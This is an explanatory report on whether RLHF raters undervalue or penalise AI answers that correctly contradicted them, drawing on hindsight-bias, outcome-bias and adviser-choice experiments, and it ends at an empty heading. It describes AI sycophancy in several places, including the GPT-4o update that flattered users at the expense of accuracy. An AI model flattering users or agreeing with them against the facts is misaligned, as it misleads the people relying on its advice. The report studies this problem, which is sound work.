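# Do human raters penalize AI systems for having correctly contradicted them?

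## How human ratings train AI, and what counts as a penalty for being right

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score an AI system's answers. Developers train a second program to predict those judgments, then adjust the AI so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. This method partly shapes how chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude respond, and it passes on the raters' biases as well as their good judgment.

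People may rate an AI system's answer lower because it contradicted them, even after the AI turns out to be right. At present, most ratings are given too early for anyone to know who was right. But researchers have begun to train models on later ratings, and how useful this is depends partly on how people rate an AI that corrected them.

### From ratings to a trained model

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Its first training, on a huge body of existing text, gives it fluency but no particular tendency to help anyone. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes what RLHF adds in four steps:

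1. Annotators rank several outputs of the model by some criterion, such as helpfulness or harm.
2. If several annotators ranked the same output, the developer merges their rankings, for instance by majority vote.
3. The developer uses the rankings to build a reward model, a program that can score any output, including outputs no person has read.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

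The reward model stands in for people because their ratings are "costly, slow, and inconsistent", in the words of *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). How it learns is clearest in an early and influential case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, showed each labeler between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a number $r$, and training fits those numbers to the labelers' choices through the formula

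$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The gap between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a labeler prefers one answer to the other. If three labelers in four prefer A, the fitted gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. Only gaps between answers to the same prompt matter, since adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward answers that score well. Points are deducted from the score if the language model drifts too far from where it started.

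Some developers skip the reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization, which Coyne treats as a close relative of RLHF. This method trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, so a bias in the ratings affects the model directly. Ratings are also seldom the only training signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture of signals covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weights on these signals shape how the finished model behaves, so the damage from a bias in one kind of rating depends on that rating's weight.

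### Who does the rating

InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors to infer what each customer wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own messages. At each turn, they saw two possible replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. Anthropic still uses hired raters. Its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to workers on data work platforms.

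Users also supply ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart emojis that users of Meta's chatbot attach to about 0.1% of messages. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to its model GPT-4o. It began withdrawing the update three days after release because the model had become markedly more sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. OpenAI thought the new signal had probably contributed, along with other changes. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* also mentions user feedback and bug reports as possible training data.

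The difference that matters here is whether these people have a view to defend. A user who asks a chatbot to confirm a plan has already formed an opinion and may have money and some pride at stake. A contractor who reads the same exchange in a batch of fifty has no such opinion or stake. Crowdworkers who invent their own requests fall in between because they wrote the messages but will not live with the results.

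The choice of rater can change what a data set rewards. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured the share of answer pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin was +23.4 percentage points among real users voting on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, +3.4 among crowdworkers playing the user, and −2.3 among recruited annotators in five countries. The three data sets also contain different conversations, so these differences can't be attributed solely to whether raters had a stake in the answer. Over all claims together, the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than the real users did (+10.6 against +8.6). A result about hired annotators may therefore not hold for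 users, and the reverse.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

A foresight rating is one that a person gives before the consequences of an answer are known. A hindsight rating is given after the consequences are known or someone has simulated them, however long that takes. A user can give a hindsight rating of AI-written code after running it a minute later, but may have to wait ten years to give one for mortgage advice.

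In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF relies mostly on immediate ratings, and they formally describe a weakness in these ratings. Raters predict how well things will go based on what they believe when the conversation ends. The AI's answer helps form that belief, so an answer can earn a high rating by making the rater too optimistic. In the paper's study of people shopping with a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, average satisfaction fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5 after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. The study doesn't test contradiction, because participants started with a requirement (such as a television with 8K resolution) but no opinion about which product met it.

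Raters who are asked to think ahead are still predicting what will happen, without the benefit of hindsight. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters ranked replies to people seeking advice and were instructed to imagine the person following the advice for the next few months. This may well make their forecasts more careful.

Training relies mostly on foresight ratings because they arrive immediately and in large numbers. By the time a long-term outcome is known, the user may have forgotten the conversation and the developer may have replaced the model. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, are much harder to model than an emoji. Even voluntary feedback clusters near the end of a chat. Meta's engineers report in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, that users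 often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and instead gave it to the final concrete answer or the goodbyes.

Another obstacle is that hired raters usually never learn what happened. Ouyang and colleagues initially had labelers mark outputs as "potentially harmful" but dropped the category because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Raters may not check even the facts they could check on the spot. Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to fact-check much, and they often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

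### Four cases and two definitions

Suppose a user is sure that a used car is in good condition. They give an AI system the advertisement and service history and ask for its assessment. The AI either agrees or warns that the gearbox is probably failing. Some weeks later, the user learns whether the AI was right and rates its answer. There are four possible outcomes, and a letter can stand for the user's score in each.

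| | AI agreed that the car was sound | AI contradicted the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Car proves sound** | *a*: agreed and was right | *d*: contradicted and was wrong |
| **Car proves faulty** | *b*: agreed and was wrong | *c*: contradicted and was right |

An outright penalty for being right means that *c* is lower than *b*, so the user scores the correct warning below the false reassurance. Reduced credit means that *c* is higher than *b* but lower than the score an uninvolved rater who knows the same facts would give the same warning.

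The choice of comparison matters more than one might expect. Here are some scores out of ten, invented for illustration.

| Case | User's score | Uninvolved rater's score |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: agreed, right | 9 | 9 |
| *b*: agreed, wrong | 3 | 2 |
| *c*: contradicted, right | 6 | 8 |
| *d*: contradicted, wrong | 2 | 3 |

An analyst who looks only at correct answers will compare *c* (6) with *a* (9) and report that users deduct three points for disagreement. But the car is faulty in *c* and sound in *a*, so the user may be unhappy about the gearbox rather than the disagreement. An analyst who looks only at faulty cars will compare *c* (6) with *b* (3) and report a three-point reward for the honest warning. The user's 6 is also two points below the uninvolved rater's 8, which is reduced credit. And if the user had scored the warning 4 on the day they received it, their opinion of it has improved.

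Averages that ignore accuracy are even worse. With equal numbers of each case, agreement averages 6 and contradiction averages 4. If instead eight of every ten agreements were wrong and eight of every ten contradictions were right, the same individual scores would give averages of 4.2 for agreement and 5.2 for contradiction.

Comparing *c* with *b* is the right test for an outright penalty because the car's condition stays the same and only the answer changes. Reward models are also trained on competing answers to the same prompt. If the user had given the correct warning a 2, it would have scored below the false reassurance, and training on such scores would push a model toward reassuring buyers of bad cars. With reduced credit, the correct answer still scores higher, but by less than it should.

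Reduced credit is harder to establish. Some users rate everything strictly, so a shortfall in *c* means little unless the same users rate the other cases about as an uninvolved person would, as the invented user does in *a*. Uninvolved raters are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that a known outcome was obvious all along, so their ratings are an imperfect standard. Buyers who ignore the warning find out that the gearbox was bad when they have to pay for a new one, but those who heed it and don't buy may never find out. Real hindsight ratings of correct warnings would therefore come disproportionately from people who ignored them.

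A penalty for being right might not be a mistake. Coyne distinguishes between treating annotators' judgments as evidence about some fact and treating annotators as having authority over how the system should behave. On the second view, a dislike of contradiction might be a preference that developers ought to respect. That seems reasonable for tone, but much less so for the gearbox example, where the user presumably wanted to know whether the car worked. A low score for the correct answer there is bad evidence about which answer served the user.

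### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that people dislike disagreement when it happens is about foresight ratings, and it has a good deal of support. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) warns that a favourable rating may reflect agreement more than accuracy. Neither observation shows how people rate an AI once they learn it was right. The buyer who resented the warning might be grateful for it after the gearbox fails.

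One claim is that people later give an AI too little credit for having been right. Testing it requires comparing their hindsight ratings with those of an uninvolved rater. A stronger claim is that people later punish the AI, and testing it requires comparing their hindsight ratings of correct contradictions with their hindsight ratings of wrong agreements. Someone could consistently accept that people dislike being contradicted and give too little credit afterwards, but deny that people ever prefer the answer that misled them.

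Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims. Psychological research on hindsight and self-protection can explain why a person might underrate a critic who was right, but it mostly concerns judgments about people. Experiments with human advisers can control both the disagreement and the outcome, so they come close to comparing *c* with *b*, though people may resent a human adviser in ways they would not resent software. Ratings of AI given before the truth is known can show whether people dislike being contradicted in the moment. Ratings given after the truth is known come closest to answering the question, provided that participants committed to a view beforehand and that the AI wrongly agreed with some of them. Field data from chatbots, tennis and university courses involve real stakes, but they make it harder to tell what caused what. Training experiments can show what a model learns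 from hindsight ratings, but their raters are often simulated and won't protect their pride unless they are programmed to.

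## What hindsight bias and self-protection do to judgments made after the outcome

A car buyer who rereads an AI's warning after the gearbox has failed knows the outcome, which the AI did not know when it gave the warning. The buyer may also have a repair bill and a reason to care whose fault it was. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how pride and knowledge of an outcome change people's judgments of what came before it. Their participants judged wars, doctors, layoffs and stock picks, but never an AI that had contradicted them. Some of the results suggest that people might rate such an AI more favorably in hindsight, and others suggest they might rate it less favorably.

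### Why correct answers look easy afterwards

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) tested students in Israel for hindsight bias, the sense that a known outcome was obvious all along. The students read short descriptions of real events whose endings they were unlikely to know, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. The campaign could have ended in a British victory, a Gurka victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the description. Four other groups were each also told that a different one of these endings had happened, so three of them were told something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the description.

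Students who believed that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57.2% on average, compared with 33.8% among students who had read no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one the reported ending seemed more likely to students who believed it. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. Believing an ending also changed how relevant students found the evidence. One line in the description was about British officers learning caution only after serious setbacks. Students rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7 if they believed the British had won, and 4.11 if they believed the Gurkas had.

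Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. This hardly helped, and the average rise was still 9.2 points. Another 94 students guessed what students at other universities had answered without knowing the ending. Those who knew an ending overestimated how likely it had seemed to the others by an average of 8.7 points. This task most resembles rating an AI, because the rater has to judge how hard a question was for someone who did not yet have the answer.

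The less likely an ending seemed to students who read only the description, the more its estimated odds rose among students who believed it had happened. An AI that correctly contradicts a confident user is telling them something they thought unlikely, so its answer may seem much more obvious to them once it proves true.

People also misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff describes an earlier study with Ruth Beyth, in which people estimated the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not. Similarly, a buyer who was 80% sure that the car was sound might remember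 being 60% sure, and so remember the AI as hardly contradicting them. The buyer would then have less reason to resent the AI, but also less reason to be grateful to it.

### How strong the bias is

Two meta-analyses found hindsight effects of nearly the same size, though they reported them on different scales. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. With two groups of equal size, that correlation corresponds to a shift of about 0.35 standard deviations. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found that knowing the outcome shifted judgments by 0.39 standard deviations on average.

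Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for trivia questions than for real events, and for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. A failed gearbox is a real event with a bad outcome, so the average figure may be too high for cases like the car buyer's.

Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, Chen and colleagues' *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeated the version where participants try to ignore the ending and found an average shift of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025) used the same version with 431 people in Brazil. It reports no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who did not,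 and a shift of only 0.12 when all the comparisons were pooled. The other failure, a 2024 study by Pinto, also found no significant difference. These failures are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers from 1975, though they don't outweigh a literature of around a hundred studies with many designs.

Some of the shift may also be reasonable. Fischhoff describes a judge who has seen four indistinguishable wars, two of which the Gurkas won. If the judge then hears of another Gurka victory, the judge should raise the estimated chance that the Gurkas win such a war. A forum post, *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, argues that people who are unsure what they used to believe can sensibly treat the outcome as a clue. The car buyer also learns from the failure that the odd entries in the service history meant trouble, and a decent mechanic might have noticed them. If so, the AI's warning was less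 impressive than it first seemed. It is harder to defend the students who overestimated what other people had thought without knowing the ending.

### How a correct answer can earn too little credit

An answer that looks obvious says little about the skill of whoever gave it. The economist Kristóf Madarász worked out the consequences for people whose job is to evaluate experts. Madarász (2012), in *Information Projection*, assumes that biased evaluators exaggerate the chance that other people had the information that the evaluators have now. If the true chance was $p$, they act as though it were

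$$p' = (1 - \rho)\,p + \rho$$

where $\rho$ is the strength of the bias, from 0 (none) to 1 (the evaluator thinks everyone knew). Suppose an adviser had a 20% chance of knowing about a defect. An evaluator with a bias of 0.5 will think the chance was 60%.

Madarász's main example is a radiologist looking for a small tumour on an unclear X-ray. Once later scans show where the tumour is, anyone looking at the first X-ray again is much more likely to see it. A biased evaluator concludes that a competent radiologist would have seen it at the time. This evaluator is too surprised when a radiologist misses the tumour and not impressed enough when one finds it.

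Experiments suggest that people make this kind of mistake about others. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, asked participants to guess how many people would spot the difference between two pictures. According to Madarász's account, only 20% of unaided people spotted it. Participants who had paid to learn the difference guessed 55%, which was less accurate than the 30% guessed by those who didn't know it. In an experiment closer to a workplace, reported in *Biases of Others* (2014), better-informed managers expected the people working for them to act as if they had the same information.

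A worked example shows how this affects credit. Suppose a rater thinks an adviser is equally likely to be strong, meaning right 90% of the time, or weak, meaning right 50% of the time. The adviser contradicts the rater and proves to be right. Strong advisers are right more often, so the rater should now lean towards thinking that this one is strong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new figure:

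$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.64$$

Now suppose that hindsight makes the answer look easy, and the rater believes that even a weak adviser would have got it right 80% of the time. The calculation becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.53$$

The rater's confidence in the adviser rises by 3 percentage points instead of 14. The rater bears no grudge and knows the adviser was right, but no longer thinks being right took much skill.

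Wrong answers are also less informative to this rater. After a wrong answer, the rater's estimate of the chance that the adviser is strong should fall from 0.50 to 0.17. With the biased figures, it falls only to 0.33, because the rater thinks the question was so easy that even weak advisers would rarely get it wrong. The gap between the rater's estimates after a right answer and after a wrong one therefore shrinks from 0.48 to 0.20. Since half of these advisers are strong and half weak, they are right 70% of the time overall, and the biased rater's average estimate is 0.47 instead of the correct 0.50. Madarász proves more generally that evaluators with this bias underrate experts on average.

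If ratings follow the rater's opinion of the adviser's skill, hindsight bias can take away credit for a correct contradiction but can't by itself cause a penalty. However easy the answer looks in hindsight, a rater who thinks skilled advisers are at least as likely as unskilled ones to get it right won't lower their opinion of an adviser for being right, or raise it for being wrong.

The calculation also doesn't depend on whether the adviser disagreed with the rater. An adviser who agreed and was right would lose credit in the same way. Advisers who disagreed should lose more credit only if hindsight raises the apparent obviousness of surprising outcomes more than expected ones, as it did in Fischhoff's experiment. And if a user and an uninvolved rater both find the warning obvious, they may both give it a 6 when it deserved an 8, and comparing their ratings won't reveal the lost credit.

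Madarász also describes cases where credit rises too much after a success, which happens when the later information would have helped strong advisers more than weak ones. Company directors may think a careful chief executive could have anticipated a price shock, and so reward one who was merely lucky. In the example above, suppose hindsight makes the rater think a strong adviser would have been right 100% of the time, while the estimate for a weak adviser stays at 50%. The probability that the adviser is strong then rises to 0.67, slightly above the correct 0.64.

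Which case applies to an AI depends on how its answer looks to a rater who knows it was true. Madarász's example of undervalued success is a simple mathematical proof, which many people can follow but few could have found. A clear explanation of why a gearbox is failing seems closer to the proof than to the price shock. If so, an AI that explains its warning well may make its own work look easy.

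Hindsight bias may also affect how willing people are to leave decisions to others. In *On the Failure of Hindsight-Biased Principals to Delegate Optimally*, Danz, Kübler and colleagues (2015) measured people's hindsight bias by asking them to predict 2010 football World Cup results and later recall their predictions. The same people played a game in which they chose whether to delegate. An earlier version of the paper, *'I'll do it by myself as I knew it all along'* (2013), reports that people with the bias made the wrong choice about delegating more often than people without it. Because the study measured the bias rather than causing it, some other trait, such as overconfidence, could explain both the bias and the wrong choices. Experiments in which people choose directly between an accurate adviser and one who agrees with them are better evidence on this point.

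### Why being right can also help

Outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time, works in the opposite direction. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their results. Although the students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, they thought better of the decision-maker's reasoning or competence after a good result, or were more willing to let the same person decide for them.

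The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, who each judged 15 cases. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of it with 692 people, each of whom saw one version of a single case. A 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Depending on the version, either the man or his doctor decided to go ahead. Participants learned whether the operation had succeeded, then rated the decision from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, although the odds were identical. Forty-four participants said that the outcome probably or definitely shouldn't count, but they too gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96).

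How outcome bias affects ratings of a correct contradiction depends on which outcome the rater considers. The AI was right that the gearbox was failing, but the purchase went badly, and the buyer may be too unhappy about it to rate anything highly. The buyer would be just as unhappy with the car, though, if the AI had called it sound. The relevant comparison for an outright penalty is between the correct warning and false reassurance about the same faulty car. Only the warning benefits from having been right, so outcome bias should widen the gap in the warning's favour.

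Outcome bias could even give a correct contradiction more credit than it deserves. An AI that warned every buyer about the gearbox, regardless of service history, would look perceptive to those whose gearbox failed. The same rater can also show both outcome bias ("it was right, so it was good advice") and hindsight bias ("anyone could have told me that"), and it is hard to predict which will affect the rating more. Aiyer and colleagues had no group that judged the operation without knowing the result, so their figures can't show how much of the difference came from extra credit for success and how much from extra blame for failure.

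Their results do contain a hint about who gets blamed. Participants rated the doctor's decision and the patient's almost equally when the operation succeeded (1.81 and 1.76), but rated the doctor's lower when it failed (0.45 against 0.90). If people treat AI advisers like the doctor, an AI that wrongly approved the car may get more blame than a buyer who made the same mistake alone. That would lower the false reassurance's score and make an outright penalty for the correct warning less likely. But the participants were reading about a stranger's operation, and a person who chose the car may assign blame differently.

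### What people say when the mistake was their own

People who suffered a bad outcome, or helped cause it, often judge it differently from people who only heard about it. Mark and Mellor (1991), in *Effect of self-relevance of an event on hindsight bias*, asked three groups how foreseeable a layoff had been. People in the surrounding community found it the most foreseeable, workers who kept their jobs found it less so, and workers who lost theirs found it the least foreseeable. The survey took place an average of 27 months after the layoff, which suggests that these differences can last. It can't show that self-protection caused them, because the groups may also have had different information before the layoff, and losing a job in a layoff is not necessarily anyone's mistake.

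A later experiment in *I couldn't have seen it coming* (Mark, Boburka and colleagues, 2003) removed some of these doubts. Two players chose hypothetical stocks while an observer watched, and one player's stock then rose or fell sharply. Players whose stock crashed called the result less foreseeable than their opponents and the observers did. When the stock soared, the three groups' ratings did not differ. People seem to deny that a result was foreseeable mainly when admitting it would make them look foolish.

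Evidence from daily life is similar. In *The Effects of Disappointment on Hindsight Bias for Real-World Outcomes*, Pezzo and Beckstead asked 153 students to estimate the chances of 30 events in their own lives over the next two months and later to recall those estimates. Among events that happened, hindsight bias was smaller for the bad ones. *I Knew We Would Win* (Louie, Curren and Harich, 2000), a study of competing teams, went further and predicted that people would show hindsight bias only when the result let them take credit.

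Pezzo (2011), in *Hindsight bias*, concludes that self-serving motives seem to strengthen hindsight bias in some circumstances and weaken it in others. Pezzo (2007), in *Making sense of failure*, contrasts defensive processing, in which people deny that they could have foreseen a failure, with retroactive pessimism, in which they ease their disappointment by deciding that success was never likely. A buyer might take comfort in saying either "nobody could have known" or "that car was always going to be trouble". Christensen-Szalanski and Willham doubted that motives were the main cause, because the pattern in their 122 studies fitted ordinary errors of reasoning better.

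A user who was warned about the gearbox can't easily claim that nobody could have known, because the warning is still in the chat. But the user could decide that the AI was lucky. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected predictions from political experts for about two decades, described excuses of this type in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts whose forecasts had failed often argued that they had almost been right or had only got the timing wrong. Others blamed a shock that no theory could have included. An expert can use any of these excuses to accept what happened without accepting that a critic had understood the situation better.

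The user could also decide that the AI is exceptionally good. In a 1997 experiment, Alicke and colleagues arranged for an accomplice to outperform each participant on a test of perceptual intelligence. Participants then rated the accomplice's ability higher than observers did. The researchers called this the genius effect and explained it as a way to protect self-esteem, since losing to a genius is no disgrace. Lassiter and Munhall disputed this motive in *The Genius Effect* (2001), arguing that people judge others by comparison with themselves and so exaggerate the ability of anyone who outperforms them.

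Both explanations predict that people who are outdone will give the one who outdid them more credit than an uninvolved person would, not less. This may apply well to AI, because a buyer can admit that a computer knows more about gearboxes without feeling like a poor judge of cars. But one correct warning is easier to dismiss as luck than a test score is. The accomplice also did better on the same test without telling participants that their own answers were wrong.

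In the updating example, crediting a correct contradiction to genius has the opposite effect from crediting it to luck. If the rater decides that only a real expert could have known, and cuts the weak adviser's chance of being right from 50% to 20%, a correct contradiction raises the probability that the adviser is strong to 0.82, compared with the unbiased 0.64. If the rater instead decides that the outcome was pure chance, and that strong and weak advisers would both be right 50% of the time, the probability stays at 0.50 whether the adviser was right or wrong.

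A user comes closest to penalizing an AI for a correct warning when they believe the outcome was all luck. They then give the warning no credit and excuse the false reassurance, so they would rate the two answers equally. Any remaining irritation at being contradicted could make them rate the correct answer lower. But a user can also protect their pride by blaming an AI that agreed with them, which would lower their rating of the false reassurance. None of these experiments measured both reactions or asked people to rate an adviser who had contradicted them.

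The table shows how each mechanism would probably change the score of a correct contradiction, compared with the score a fair rater would give.

| Mechanism | What the rater may think | Probable effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight bias and information projection | "Anyone could have seen that." | Lower, unless the rater thinks only skilled advisers could have used the information |
| Misremembering one's own prediction | "I suspected it myself." | Lower credit for the answer, but also less resentment of the disagreement |
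| Outcome bias | "It was right, so it was good advice." | Higher |
| Retroactive pessimism | "That car was always going to be trouble." | Lower |
| Denying that the outcome was foreseeable | "It was a lucky guess." | Lower, with little difference between right and wrong answers |
| Exaggerating the ability of someone who did better | "It must be brilliant at this." | Higher, possibly above an uninvolved rater's score |

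## Experiments with human advisers who disagreed and were right

Hindsight bias and bruised pride could lower the score of a correct contradiction, and outcome bias could raise it. Experiments can show which effect is stronger. When an adviser disagrees with people and they then learn that the adviser was right, most of them go back to that adviser. In other experiments, though, people liked or trusted someone less for bringing unwelcome information, or refused help from a person they knew had done better than they had. The results conflict partly because many of the less favourable studies never compared a correct contradiction with a wrong agreement.

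### How a judge-adviser experiment works

In a judge-adviser experiment, a participant answers a question, hears an adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer. The researchers control how often the adviser is right and how often the adviser agrees with the participant. In some versions, the participant sees the correct answer (called outcome feedback) before moving on to the next question.

When the answers are numbers, researchers usually measure reliance by the weight of advice:

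$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Suppose someone thinks that Roger Bannister ran the first four-minute mile in 1960, an adviser says 1950, and the person settles on 1956. They moved four of the ten years towards the adviser's answer, so the weight on the advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it fully. For questions with two possible answers, researchers can measure how far the participant's confidence moves towards the adviser's answer. People tend to give advice less weight than their own opinion whoever it comes from, so a low weight alone is not a sign of resentment.

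Researchers can also let participants choose who advises them next, or ask them to rate each adviser. A choice mainly reflects which adviser participants expect to be useful, while a rating can also reflect how much they like the adviser. Ratings are the closest of these measures to the scores people give AI systems.

### An accurate adviser against an agreeing one

For *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) ran nine online experiments and analysed data from 360 people. Each participant answered one series of questions with each of two advisers, and could then choose which of the two to hear from on each later question. Software generated all the advice, and each adviser appeared as an avatar.

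In the most relevant of these experiments, participants dated twentieth-century events by placing a marker on a timeline. The accurate adviser's answers were on average about 4 years from the truth and about 16 years from the participant's own estimate. For the agreeable adviser, these distances were reversed. While getting to know the advisers, only some participants saw the correct year after each question. No one saw correct answers in the final stage, when participants chose between the advisers.

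Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Psychology of advisor choice* describes a preregistered replication with 33 people. The 19 who had seen the correct years picked the accurate adviser 81% of the time, compared with 49% for the 14 who had not. The published article combines this replication with an earlier pilot. In the combined data, the 31 people with feedback picked the accurate adviser 83% of the time, compared with 49% for the 29 without it.

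These samples are small, but the effect is large. The 95% confidence interval for the combined feedback group is 75% to 92%, so chance is a poor explanation for the preference. Even with feedback, a few participants in the replication mostly chose the adviser who agreed with them, but the samples are less useful for estimating how common such people are.

Participants who had feedback also relied more on the accurate adviser's answers. On some questions, both advisers gave the same kind of answer, one that was close to neither the truth nor the participant's estimate. In the replication, participants with feedback gave the accurate adviser's answers to these questions 0.30 more weight than the agreeing adviser's. Without feedback, there was no clear difference.

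This comes close to comparing a correct contradiction (*c* in the used-car example) with a wrong agreement (*b*). Participants' first markers covered the right year on only 42% of questions, so the accurate adviser often contradicted people who were wrong, while the agreeing adviser endorsed their mistakes. The agreeing adviser should have won if people held correct contradictions against an adviser strongly enough to prefer a flatterer, but lost by a wide margin.

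However, participants' choices may not show how they would have rated the advisers. A participant could find the accurate adviser irritating and still pick it, since the advisers offered only help with dates. Jaquiery and Yeung also asked participants to rate the advisers' likeability, ability and benevolence, but did not analyse the answers, which they considered generally uninformative.

Another pair of experiments gave people two advisers with similar accuracy (67% and 71%), one of whom agreed with them more often. People without feedback chose the more agreeable adviser 63% of the time. People with feedback chose that adviser 52% of the time, which is no clear preference. This difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiments are weaker evidence that learning the truth removes people's preference for advisers who agree with them.

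### Why agreement can stand in for accuracy

People who favour an agreeable adviser before they know the truth need not be protecting their pride. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, argue that agreement is often a sensible clue to accuracy. Take a question with two possible answers. If a participant is right with probability $a$ and an adviser with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

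$$P(\text{agree}) = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

A participant who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions, and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%. The participant can therefore tell the better adviser from the worse one by counting agreements, even without learning the answers. Agreement is a more useful clue when participants also consider their own confidence. An adviser who contradicts an answer the participant is certain of is probably wrong, but contradicting a guess is little evidence either way. Pescetelli and Yeung call this strategy the agreement-in-confidence heuristic.

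The strategy fails when the adviser's answers depend on the participant's, because an adviser who repeats the participant's opinion will agree with it whether or not it is correct. Even so, this account gives some reason for optimism about ratings made in hindsight. If people mark down a contradiction only because they take it as a sign of error, they should stop once they learn that it was correct.

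The account doesn't explain everything, though. Jaquiery and Yeung expected that people without feedback would prefer the agreeing adviser to the accurate one, but they found an even split. Some participants always chose the agreeing adviser, some always chose the accurate one, and the rest fell in between.

Pescetelli and Yeung also found that agreement helped an adviser when people did have feedback. In their second experiment, 46 participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots. Two of their four computer-controlled advisers were right about 80% of the time and the other two about 60%. In each pair, one adviser agreed with the participant about 80% of the time and the other about 60%. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, so they could work out which advisers had been right.

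These 23 people gave higher ratings to advisers who were more accurate and to those who agreed with them more. Accuracy had a considerably larger effect than agreement (0.20 against 0.06 on a measure of the share of variation explained). Advisers who agreed more also had more influence on people's answers, though accuracy again had a larger effect.

The design lets us work out what preferring the more agreeable adviser implies. The table shows what participants could expect from every ten encounters with each of the two 80%-accurate advisers.

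| Adviser's answer | More agreeable adviser | Less agreeable adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed and was right | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Agreed and was wrong | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Contradicted and was right | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Contradicted and was wrong | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The less agreeable adviser gave one more right contradiction and one more wrong contradiction than the more agreeable one, and one fewer of each kind of agreement. In the invented scores for the used car, the buyer gave the two kinds of agreement a total of 12 points (9 + 3) and the two kinds of contradiction 8 (6 + 2), while the uninvolved rater gave each pair 11. The uninvolved rater would therefore rate these two advisers equally, and the buyer would prefer the more agreeable one. Participants in the experiment also preferred the more agreeable adviser.

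This is the best evidence from judge-adviser experiments that people might give less credit for correct contradictions, but it has other possible explanations. Participants may have given full credit for correct contradictions and been especially harsh about wrong ones. They may also have struggled to track four advisers' accuracy over 440 questions, so they used agreement as a clue despite the feedback. The ratings combined questions about accuracy, likeability, trustworthiness and influence, so a high score could partly mean that people liked the adviser. Liking is a less obvious explanation for the agreeable advisers' greater influence on people's answers.

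### People who turn down better answers

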